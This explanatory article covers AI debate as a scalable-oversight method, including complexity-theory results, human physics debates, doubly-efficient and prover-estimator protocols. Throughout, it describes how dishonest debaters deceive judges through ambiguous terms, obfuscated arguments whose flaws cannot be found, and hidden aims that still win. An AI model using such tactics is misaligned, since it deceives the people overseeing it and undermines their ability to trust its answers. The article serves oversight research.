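# Efficiency and stability assumptions in AI debate protocols

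## What is an AI debate protocol, and how does complexity theory model one?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers a human cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who argued better, and training rewards the winner. A debate protocol is the set of rules for who may write what and when, what the judge looks at, and how the judge assigns the reward. The theory behind these protocols comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or interaction needed to solve them.

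### The training problem

Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, compares using raters who can't to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would have the same incentive if laypeople rated its answers.

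Length alone can also make an AI system's output hard to judge. Suppose a system drafts a contract of 1,024 clauses. A lawyer can judge any single clause in five minutes, but reading all of them takes about 85 hours and yields only one training example. Sampling a few clauses isn't enough, because one bad clause can ruin the contract.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ordered tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can perform some tasks, so an AI system can learn them by imitation. A person cannot perform others, such as controlling a simulated robot to do a backflip, but can judge the result on sight. In harder tasks, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. In harder tasks still, the objections to those answers also have subtle flaws, and so on. They proposed letting a second AI system look for the flaws.

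In the simplest version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

In the contract case, Alice claims that the contract is sound. Bob objects that clause 612 lets the supplier raise prices without notice. Alice replies that clause 40 requires ninety days' notice for every price change, and Bob answers that clause 40 expires after the first year. The lawyer now only has to check the date clause 40 expires. She never reads most of the contract because she relies on Bob's incentive to raise the best objection he knows. This is also why a debater who switches to another line of argument loses under optimal play. If Bob moves from clause 612 to clause 700, he concedes that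 his first objection failed.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment. In their own small test, an image classifier judged handwritten digits but saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, after each had committed to a digit, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Without the commitment, the figure fell to 74.4%, so much of the advantage came from stopping the liar from switching digits midway. However, the players could not misreport the pixels, and their moves came from a search algorithm rather than from trained debaters.

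Human debates in ordinary language went worse. Barnes and colleagues ran debates on tricky physics questions and found that free-form argument did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The group concluded that honest strategies need a systematic advantage, and moved to stricter formats in which each round takes up one claim from the round before. A formal model can be used to prove or refute that a given set of rules provides this advantage.

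### The formal model

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the model in terms that each correspond to a part of the contract.

A *problem* is a yes-or-no question asked of many possible inputs. Formally, it is the set L of inputs whose answer is "yes". Here an input x is a contract together with the client's instructions, and x belongs to L if every clause matches the instructions.

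The model represents human judgement as an *oracle* O, a black box that takes a question of limited length and returns 1 or 0 in a single step. One query might be whether clause 612 matches the instructions. The only way to learn the oracle's answer to a question is to ask it. A person has to give a rating each time the judge queries the oracle, but when a debater queries it, the AI system predicts what a person would say, which uses computing power but no human time.

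The *procedure* M is an algorithm that may query the oracle. For the contract, M queries the oracle about each clause in order and keeps a bit that stays 1 as long as every answer has been 1. M represents what a patient human with unlimited time would do, and in practice it could be a plan in plain English. M decides the problem if its output is 1 exactly when x belongs to L. Correctness is therefore relative to the oracle. If lawyers systematically misread clause 612, the "correct" answer in the model contains their mistake.

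The *transcript* is the record of M's run, one bit per step, and its last bit is the output. Each bit depends on only a few others. For example, the running bit after clause 612 depends only on the running bit after clause 611 and the oracle's verdict on clause 612, so anyone can check that step without looking at the rest. A transcript with a wrong final bit must therefore contain at least one step that fails its check, and debate protocols get most of their power from this fact.

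The debate itself consists of two debaters, A (Alice, who argues for "yes") and B (Bob, who argues for "no"), and a verifier V, the formal stand-in for the judge. After a fixed number of rounds V outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Two numbers c and s, with c above one half and s below it, express what a good protocol guarantees:

- **Completeness:** if the true answer is "yes", honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
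- **Soundness:** if the true answer is "no", honest Bob holds Alice's chance of winning to at most s, whatever she does.

With a deterministic oracle, c can be 1 and s can be 0. In the contract case, Alice might write out the transcript, Bob might name one step, and the verifier would check only that step. The check passes whichever step Bob names if the contract is sound, but otherwise at least one step fails and Bob names it.

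The model separately counts the honest debaters' computing time, the judge's computing time, and the judge's oracle queries. In the contract example, each honest debater must predict about a thousand verdicts, while the judge requests one. The guarantees hold even if the dishonest opponent has unlimited computing time, so the debaters' time limit applies only to the honest side.

### How far debate reaches

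To find out which problems debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an arbitrary algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve problems in the class P. If one AI system, Alice, may offer evidence x for H to check, it can solve problems in NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, Alice wins if there is some x that H accepts whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another quantifier.

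When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that debate can decide form the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem expresses every PSPACE problem as such a chain of alternating quantifiers, and each ∃ can be read as Alice's move and each ∀ as Bob's.

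A short debate can check the result of a very large computation, such as a count. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 37 of the 1,024 clauses oblige the client to pay something, with 20 in the first half of the contract and 17 in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits the count for that half, and they repeat the process. After ten splits, one clause remains with a claim of 0 or 1, and the judge reads that clause to check the claim. The 2018 paper uses the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ in about n rounds, with the judge only adding numbers and testing a single one for primality.

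*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, about log₂(s) + 3 bits suffice. For the contract, 1,023 gates can combine the 1,024 verdicts into one. The judge reads ten bits to learn which gate Bob disputes and three more to check that gate. More generally, the paper proves that a judge who reads a number of bits logarithmic in the input length can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra advice for each input length. The paper still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

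### Why one honest-sounding AI is not enough

An earlier theorem in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE, shows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, which needs no second debater. In an interactive proof, one prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has polynomial time and can flip coins in private. The verifier must accept true statements with probability above 2/3, and false ones with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does. The PCP theorem shows that any efficiently checkable solution can be encoded so that a verifier can test it by reading a constant number of bits at random places. If these results applied to human judgement, a person could check the answers of a single AI system with a few spot checks.

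Both theorems fail once the computation contains a black box. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP differs from PSPACE for almost every oracle, and the core of their argument applies to the contract. Suppose the judge has time to query 20 of the 1,024 clauses, choosing them at random or on the prover's advice. Some clause then has at most a 2% chance of being queried. If that clause is spoiled and the prover sends exactly the messages it would have sent for the sound contract, the judge's chance of accepting falls by at most two percentage points, from above 66% to above 64%, even though the true answer has changed from "yes" to "no". Cleverer questions don't help, because the judge can see a difference only by querying that clause.

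Ordinary interactive proofs use algebra to avoid this problem. The verifier turns the computation into a polynomial and evaluates it at random values other than 0 and 1, where a single lie changes the result almost everywhere. To do this, the verifier needs the computation's formula. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* that when the computation uses an oracle, the verifier cannot efficiently compute the polynomial that extends the oracle's function to these other values. A lawyer, for example, can judge a clause that a computer stores as zeros and ones, but not a "clause" with a 7 among its digits.

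The PCP theorem fails just as badly relative to an oracle. The original theorem requires reading only a constant number of bits of the proof, but Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, constructed an oracle for which reading nᵏ bits is not enough for any fixed k. He too attributed the failure to the algebra, and supported this explanation by showing that IP = PSPACE holds again when the oracle itself has the right algebraic form.

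A second prover helps only if it competes with the first. The negative result of Chang and colleagues extends to systems in which the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate but share the goal of convincing it. An opponent helps because Bob can go through all 1,024 clauses himself and name the spoiled one, and the judge can then check his claim with a single query. The halving game also avoids the negative result, because it ends in one step that the judge can check with one query.

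These theorems are about black boxes, and human judgement has regularities that a random oracle lacks. The theorems therefore don't rule out a single-AI method that works with real people, but such a method would have to exploit something about how people judge, not just ask them questions.

### Why honesty needs a winning strategy that it can afford

In self-play, a model plays a game against copies of itself, and training makes the moves that won more likely. AlphaZero learned Go this way. Training rewards only winning, so a debater trained this way becomes honest only if honesty is a winning strategy.

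Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated each question in their 2023 model as a zero-sum game in which Alice's payoff is her probability of winning and Bob's is one minus that. Completeness means that if the answer is "yes", Alice has a strategy that guarantees her a payoff of at least c. Soundness means that if the answer is "no", Bob has a strategy that guarantees him at least 1 − s. Both c and 1 − s exceed one half, so the debater defending the correct answer has the advantage.

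Training might not find those strategies. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a copy that has started lying again. They knew of no theory that rules this out.

A more basic difficulty is that a winning strategy can exist even if no one can compute it. Suppose the question about the contract is now whether any set of ten clauses, triggered together, makes the client liable for the supplier's debts. The lawyer can judge one set in one query, but there are more than 10²³ sets. Alice falsely declares that no harmful set exists. The 2018 theorem still holds, because Bob would win by naming a harmful set. But if finding one takes a search that no AI system can run, Bob can't name one, so Alice gets the reward and training reinforces her lie.

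*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the assumption of unbounded debaters too strong. A dishonest debater can even create this difficulty on purpose by making an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument known to contain an error that neither side can efficiently locate.

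## Why does it matter how much computation the honest debater needs?

Geoffrey Irving and others pointed out early on that the honest side's best move might be too hard to compute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments in which people arguing in ordinary language could often deliberately create this problem for an honest opponent, and none of the rule changes tested prevented it.

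### The experiments with human debaters

The experiments continued the OpenAI project of 2019. People who understood physics stood in for the AI systems, and people without that knowledge stood in for the human judge. The debaters included members of the research group and hired contractors. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest, while the other defended a worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

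The group wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Judges hired online were often inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

The group kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win. Once each round dealt with a single disputed claim, these debaters began using ambiguous words. One argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and in that case no spill follows. The debater switched between this meaning and one that included the air, depending on which step was being challenged.

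Cross-examination removes this escape. The protocol saves a copy of a debater when she makes a statement. Her opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which step he is attacking. If the copy keeps to one meaning, he knows which step to attack, and if it doesn't, he can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found that, in the formal model with unbounded debaters, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

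The group also adopted a scoring rule under which a debater does best, on average, by stating her real probability. If the judge instead rewarded whoever came closer to the outcome, overstatement would usually win. For a claim with a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who said 99.99% would beat an honest one who said 98% in 98% of cases.

These rules did not help when the dishonest debater was consistent and the honest one couldn't find the mistake. In an early case described by Barnes and colleagues, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But on the dishonest side, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly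 sure this argument contained an error but could not find it. Cross-examining a copy of the dishonest debater would not have helped, because the copy would have defended every step the same way and would not have known which one was false.

Barnes and Christiano then found that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To defend a false answer, the debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She asserts the subclaim, argues that it implies her answer, and then defends both claims in the same way.

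The recipe works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false (the implication if A is true, and "A" if it isn't), but nobody knows which. If A is false, she can defend it by picking another unsettled statement B and asserting "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Again, exactly one is false. She can split the implication "A implies F" similarly. After d rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 2ᵈ assertions is false.

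The physics debates provide worked examples, not win rates, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes added that her honest debaters may have used poor tactics and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

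### A number with two secret factors

Suppose, for example, that Alice falsely claims that 91 is prime. Every composite number has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, so if 91 is composite, at least one number from 2 to 9 divides it. Alice claims that none of these eight numbers does. She splits her claim into "no factor from 2 to 5" and "no factor from 6 to 9", Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half again. After three splits a single number remains, and the judge tries the division. Of the eight possible final claims, only the one about 7 is false, because 91 = 7 × 13.

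Bob can know that Alice is wrong without knowing that 7 divides 91. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is an odd prime, then dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, but Bob can't tell from the 64 which half of Alice's argument to dispute. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and replaces the 2 with randomly chosen bases. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases show that it is composite. The test is fast even for huge numbers, because repeated squaring reaches an enormous power in few steps.

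RSA-2048 is a published challenge number of 617 digits, the product of two secret primes. About two thousand squarings are enough to show that it is composite. To dispute the correct half every time, however, Bob would have to find one of the primes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that no known algorithm does this in polynomial time. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring a 270-digit challenge number with the AI model Claude in September 2026. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder by the same method. Rumors that an AI lab had cracked it prompted a review by Germany's cybersecurity agency, according to The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). As of December 5, though, no lab had announced a break, as Stone (2026) noted in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*

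Alice's side of this debate takes almost no computation. She writes down the endpoints of two intervals per round, and 1,024 halvings narrow the full range to a single number. Neither debater knows the factors. Alice doesn't need them, but Bob, a copy of the same AI system with about the same computing power, would need them to refute her. Training therefore rewards Alice for lying, as it does with the harmful set of ten clauses.

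### The cost of guessing

If Bob cannot find the flaw, he can still pick subclaims at random. Splitting each claim into q subclaims for d levels produces qᵈ final claims. If one is false, a random path reaches it on average once in qᵈ debates, which is once in eight for 91 and about once in 10³⁰⁸ for RSA-2048. Splitting into tenths instead of halves reduces the number of rounds from 1,024 to 309 but leaves the odds about the same.

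Guessing is also wasteful in much smaller cases. Suppose one of the 1,024 clauses in the contract from the earlier example is bad, and neither debater can tell which. Bob has to guess, so he finds it in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The lawyer judges one clause per debate, so catching the bad clause once takes her, on average, as long as reading the whole contract.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as a reward gap, the difference in expected reward between an honest and a dishonest Alice. With random guessing, the gap is only 1/qᵈ, so training needs about qᵈ debates before Bob catches the flaw once. A heavier penalty for a false final claim would widen the gap, but it would still take just as many debates for the first penalty to occur.

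Guessing works better when an argument contains many flaws, so a dishonest debater tries to include few. Barnes and colleagues gave a method for doing this in counting problems. Suppose both debaters know a total exactly but can only estimate how it divides among 1,024 blocks, and Alice overstates the total by 8. She estimates the count in each half, then adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to her false total, and repeats this at each later split. On average, each half is 4 too high, each quarter is 2 too high, and each block, after ten splits, is 8/1,024 too high. If her estimates are good, only about eight of the 1,024 final claims are wrong, each by one, and Bob catches her by guessing in about one debate out of 128.

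Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if guessing would reveal its flaws. The argument must therefore either be small enough to search or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from NEXP to MA, where one side can write out a complete proof of reasonable length and a judge who may flip coins can check it. The hope had been that debaters could show that an argument too long for anyone to write out was sound by exploring only a small part of it.

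### Two ways to fail

Besides letting Bob guess, the judge could refuse to believe large arguments whenever Bob says they contain a flaw. But then a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct argument. If the debate is about 97, which is prime, instead of 91, Alice's argument has the same form, but all eight of its final claims, about the numbers from 2 to 9, are true. Bob can still say, dishonestly this time, what he said honestly about 91, that there must be a factor somewhere but he can't find it.

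If Alice wins whenever the final claim passes its check, she wins the debate about the number 91 with probability 7/8 when Bob guesses. The protocol then accepts a false argument, which is a failure of soundness. If Bob instead wins by saying a flaw exists, honest Alice always loses the debate about the number 97. This is a failure of completeness, because the protocol cannot accept a true argument of the same form.

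A compromise between these rules doesn't work either. Suppose a judge checks one randomly chosen final claim, has no other evidence, and sides with Alice with probability c when her argument is true. If her argument contains one hidden flaw, the debate looks the same to him unless it ends at the false claim, which happens with probability 1/qᵈ. He therefore sides with dishonest Alice with probability at least c − 1/qᵈ. For an argument with 1,024 final claims, her chance of winning is at most about a tenth of a percentage point lower with a false argument than with a true one. Any gain in completeness therefore reduces soundness by almost as much.

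Rejecting the interval argument for 97 does little harm, because Alice can prove that 97 is prime in other ways. But the honest physics debaters often had no short alternative. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest arguments, each with around 30 claims and less than half of its tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

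They suspected that many important decisions are like this. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check step by step. The expert relies on concepts that the layperson lacks, and trusts them because they have worked before. An argument that avoids those concepts can be far longer, and even the expert may not see where it goes wrong.

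### Telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones

In prover-estimator debate, Bob answers an obfuscated argument with probabilities instead of naming the flaw. Barnes wrote in her 2025 comments that this protocol should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims recursively. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked whether she had already thought of obfuscated arguments as a problem only for completeness. He expected that most people who knew about them had not, and that the new result should matter more to those people. Barnes answered that she had always seen a completeness problem and did not think the protocol solved the original examples. Soundness alone is easy to get, because a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. The question in the 2020 post was how to tell a certain class of large honest arguments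 from obfuscated ones.

Barnes proposed distinguishing the two kinds of argument by asking whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw. A proof that the Miller–Rabin test works may have many steps, but debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct. If an opponent cannot name a false step in such a proof, that is evidence that none exists. The same inference fails for the argument about factor intervals, because the opponent could not have found the false step anyway.

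The judge must also be able to see this difference. Barnes and Christiano thought the judge probably could in the factoring example, since the debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring. In physics, the honest debater may only have a feeling, from many earlier problems, that the other side's approach makes things messy. She can't break that feeling into steps for a layperson to check.

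*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a test that might replace such intuitions. Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice can't give it, he has evidence that she had no basis for her claims about the original number. The test works only if Alice cannot tell Bob's planted question from a genuine one, and if Bob can create such questions together with their answers. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, in which Bob cannot feasibly create even one question with its answer. Alice might also answer "I don't know" to the planted question, which counts against her only if the judge has reason to believe that the two questions are equally hard.

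The problem may be rarer in practice than the physics debates suggest. In 2025, Barnes considered it plausible that her recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. She also thought that honest debaters might usually have a compact argument that survives errors in some of its steps. But she gave the counterexample of a model that translates a language it learned without seeing translated texts. The model may know what a sentence means from patterns across its training data, but have no short argument for that meaning that a human could check.

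## How does doubly-efficient debate keep honesty cheap, and what must be written out in return?

Obfuscated arguments succeed because finding the error would take more computation than the honest debater has. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this search by having the debaters argue about a computation that each of them can run in full, so the honest debater finds the error by running it himself.

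*Doubly-efficient debate* gets its name because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computing time. In the formal definition, honest debaters run in time polynomial in the length of the input, while the dishonest debater may compute without a time limit. The judge's running time grows at most linearly with the length of the input and of a single question to the human-judgement oracle. The number of questions the judge asks grows more slowly than the input, and ideally stays constant.

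In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure computation against T, the number of steps the procedure M takes if everyone trusts each step. The honest debater should be able to win using only slightly more than T steps.

### Halving the computation

Suppose M takes 1,024 steps to process each of the contract's 1,024 clauses. For each clause, which is short, M copies the text bit by bit into a question for the oracle, asks the question, and updates the running bit, which stays 1 as long as every verdict has been 1. The run takes 1,048,576 steps in total.

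A *configuration* is a snapshot of the program between two steps. It contains everything in working memory, the program's current position and the instruction that comes next, so anyone who has it can continue the run without knowing what came before. The halving protocol uses these snapshots:

1. Alice claims that the run ends in a configuration whose running bit is 1.
2. She states the configuration halfway through the run.
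3. Bob picks the half that he considers faulty, and Alice states the configuration halfway through that half. They repeat this until a single step remains.
4. The judge checks that every configuration is well formed and that the last step follows the rules of M, which takes at most one oracle query.

Suppose only clause 612 is bad, so the true running bit drops to 0 there. Alice correctly states that the bit is still 1 at the halfway point, after clause 512, and Bob picks the second half. She must then state the bit after clause 768, where the true value is 0. If she writes 1, Bob challenges clauses 513 to 768. If she writes 0, he challenges the clauses after 768, where the 0 would have to turn back into a 1. Ten rounds narrow the dispute to one clause, and ten more narrow it to one step, such as the oracle's verdict on clause 612, at which point the lawyer reads that clause.

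Bob needs only a record of his own run to choose which half to dispute. The disputed stretch always begins with a configuration he knows is correct and ends with one he knows is wrong. If Alice's midpoint is wrong, he picks the first half, and if it is right, he picks the second, so the new stretch also has a correct beginning and a wrong end. The last remaining step therefore leads from a correct configuration to a wrong one and fails the judge's check. If the contract is sound, an honest Alice states true configurations throughout, and the last step passes whichever halves Bob picks.

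By Theorem 5.1 of the paper, if M needs S bits of memory, each honest debater runs in time proportional to T log T, and the judge runs in time proportional to S log T and makes a constant number of oracle queries. If the contract is in read-only storage and the working memory is 2,000 bits, the judge reads about 20 configurations, or 40,000 bits.

Complexity theorists have long used this recursion to prove results about PSPACE, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their noise-free theorems as a warm-up. But a PSPACE computation can take 2ⁿ steps, and Bob would have to run it to know which half is faulty, which is feasible only if T is polynomial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compare the protocol with the best known single-prover method, in which the judge's time grows with S² instead of S. That method relies on the PCP theorem, so it fails when M consults a human.

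### Writing out the whole transcript

The judge's work in the halving protocol depends on M's memory. If M compared each clause with notes on all the earlier ones and needed 500,000 bits of memory, the 20 configurations would total 10 million bits, about ten times the length of the transcript. The simpler protocol behind Theorem 5.3 avoids this dependence. As in the first contract example, Alice writes out the whole transcript, Bob names one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob also names the bits the step depends on, so the judge knows where to look.

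Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this protocol as debate with cross-examination because the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript. Their definition also covers questioning a copy of a debater, but this protocol doesn't do that.

To find a faulty step, Bob runs M and compares his transcript with Alice's until they first differ. All earlier bits agree, so Alice's bit at that point can't follow from the bits it depends on. In the contract example, Alice might write that the oracle approved clause 612, record the oracle's rejection but leave the running bit at 1, or miscopy the clause so that the oracle judges a harmless text. Each lie produces a wrong bit, and Bob's comparison stops there. If she miscopied the clause, the judge can check the disputed bit against the contract without asking the lawyer.

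| | Halving protocol | Transcript protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | One configuration per round | Every step of the run |
| Honest debater's time | T log T | T log T |
| Judge's time | S log T | l log T |
| Judge's oracle queries | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Rounds in the contract example | 20 | 1 |

Here l is the length of one oracle question. In the example, a question has about 1,000 bits, and each bit has a 20-bit address in the transcript. The judge's software therefore handles roughly 20,000 bits, however much memory M uses. Each honest debater runs about a million steps. The theorem assumes that the debaters predict the lawyer's verdicts correctly.

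### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues separately study how much the judge must read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, across the input and the debate, that a judge must read in a protocol where the honest side can always win. The debate can be any length. The bound of log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates comes from applying the transcript protocol to gates instead of steps.

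If the rules of a debate require the judge to read everything and then run a calculation of m gates to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to a faulty gate in it. The judge then again reads only log₂(m) + 3 bits. The result about PSPACE/poly depends on this step, because debates about PSPACE problems need a judge whose calculation has polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n.

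A judge can't read much less than this. If he reads k bits, choosing each one based on those before it, he can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. When the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, he must be able to reach them all, so k must be about 20 or more. Letting him toss coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits. It would be hard to prove that some problem requires much more reading. A proof that an NP problem with n input bits requires the judge to read log₂(n) + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best known bound of this kind is about 5n.

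Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That figure matches the minimum, but their protocol can need more. If the judge's calculation has n² gates, which is a trillion here, the judge reads 43 bits. This is still very few, but the number of bits read is a poor measure of how much time a human judge, such as a lawyer, would spend. The model contains no human-judgement oracle, and the paper lists adding one as an open problem.

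It also leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. This should matter little for a circuit of moderate size, because the honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit, but no efficient honest strategy is known for PSPACE problems in general.

### When Alice has to find the solution herself

People can often say how to check a solution to a problem even when they can't say how to find one. Theorem 7.1 of the 2023 paper covers this case. Alice first writes down a *witness* (a proposed solution), and the debaters then run the transcript protocol on the procedure that checks it. The amount of work stays essentially the same if Alice already has the witness, since the theorem's bounds exclude the work of finding it. Bob doesn't need to find a witness, because if the true answer is "no", every witness fails its check and he can refute whichever one Alice offers.

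*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the difference with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She could write the plan herself: search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run certain statistics. Alice would carry out the plan, and Bob might dispute her verdict that a particular study is flawed. With a witness, the researcher only asks the question, and Alice provides both the plan and a step-by-step justification of it, which together form the witness. M then consists of checking every step of the justification and carrying out the plan.

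Several plans may pass, and a correct verdict doesn't determine which one Alice chooses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a similar freedom in the noisy version of the protocol lets a debater pursue a hidden aim and still win.

The theorem helps only with claims that have a short witness. Alice can support a claim that the contract contains a harmful set of ten clauses by naming the set. But to show that it contains none, she has to check every set, because a black-box oracle offers no shortcut, and this would take about ten million years at a billion sets per second.

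### Why obfuscation fails here

In the interval argument about RSA-2048, Alice asserts that a certain range contains no factor, and neither debater can tell whether this is true. In doubly-efficient debate, a transcript cannot include such an assertion, because every line must be either a mechanical step of M, which anyone can recompute, or a verdict that a human could give and both debaters can predict.

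If M is trial division, the transcript for RSA-2048 contains about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, so Alice can't write it. M could instead use the Fermat test, which takes on the order of ten billion elementary steps and is easy for a computer. If Alice falsely claims the remainder is 1, she must write a wrong digit somewhere, and Bob finds it by doing the same calculation.

Bob can therefore find out that Alice is wrong, and where, by rerunning M once. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice, because M and the oracle's answers determine every bit of the transcript. So only one transcript passes every check, and it ends in 0 if the true answer is "no".

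### The price of a complete argument

The proofs require that a human-checkable argument of polynomial length exists and that Alice writes all of it. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to software. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might object that one function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, the coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version, and nobody has to write about the rest of the code. In doubly-efficient debate, the coder must first document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

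This burden continues after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debate to run whenever people use the model, but without a human judge. Users trust Alice's output as long as Bob points out no flaw.

The length of a complete argument depends on how much human-checkable reasoning differs from the AI system's own. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* appeals to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so a human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer than the AI system's version. The post concedes that this may still be far too long. If the AI system needs a million steps and the human-checkable version needs the cube of that, Alice has to write 10¹⁸ steps. A model might have learned a fast heuristic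 from its training data whose full justification is as long as the data.

The appeal to the thesis also has a gap. A person can check each multiplication inside a neural network, but a transcript of the multiplications proves only that the network outputs "yes", not that "yes" is the right answer.

Recursion saves writing only if Bob can tell which step is wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 top-level steps that an AI system can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full transcript has a million steps. If Alice writes the top level and expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But if the top level is an obfuscated argument, Bob can't tell which step is wrong, so he has to expand all of them, which brings back the million steps.

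Google DeepMind's safety team, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), called the result "not quite yet what we want" because the honest strategy is efficient relative to the length of the human-judgeable argument, and the team wanted efficiency relative to the length of the AI-judgeable one. The 2023 paper lists the same limit as an open problem. An honest Alice who knows the right answer but can't write the complete argument loses, so the protocol stays sound but rejects some true claims.

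### Does the requirement exclude ordinary expertise?

In the comments on the DeepMind summary, a user called bhauth argued that explicit arguments leave out a great deal. People and neural networks can often sense that something is unlikely without being able to explain why, and this sense may be more accurate than any argument they could give. A debater limited to explicit arguments would then be weaker than the model itself. Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, strongly agreed that this was a challenge and wrote that the theory group was thinking about how to address it.

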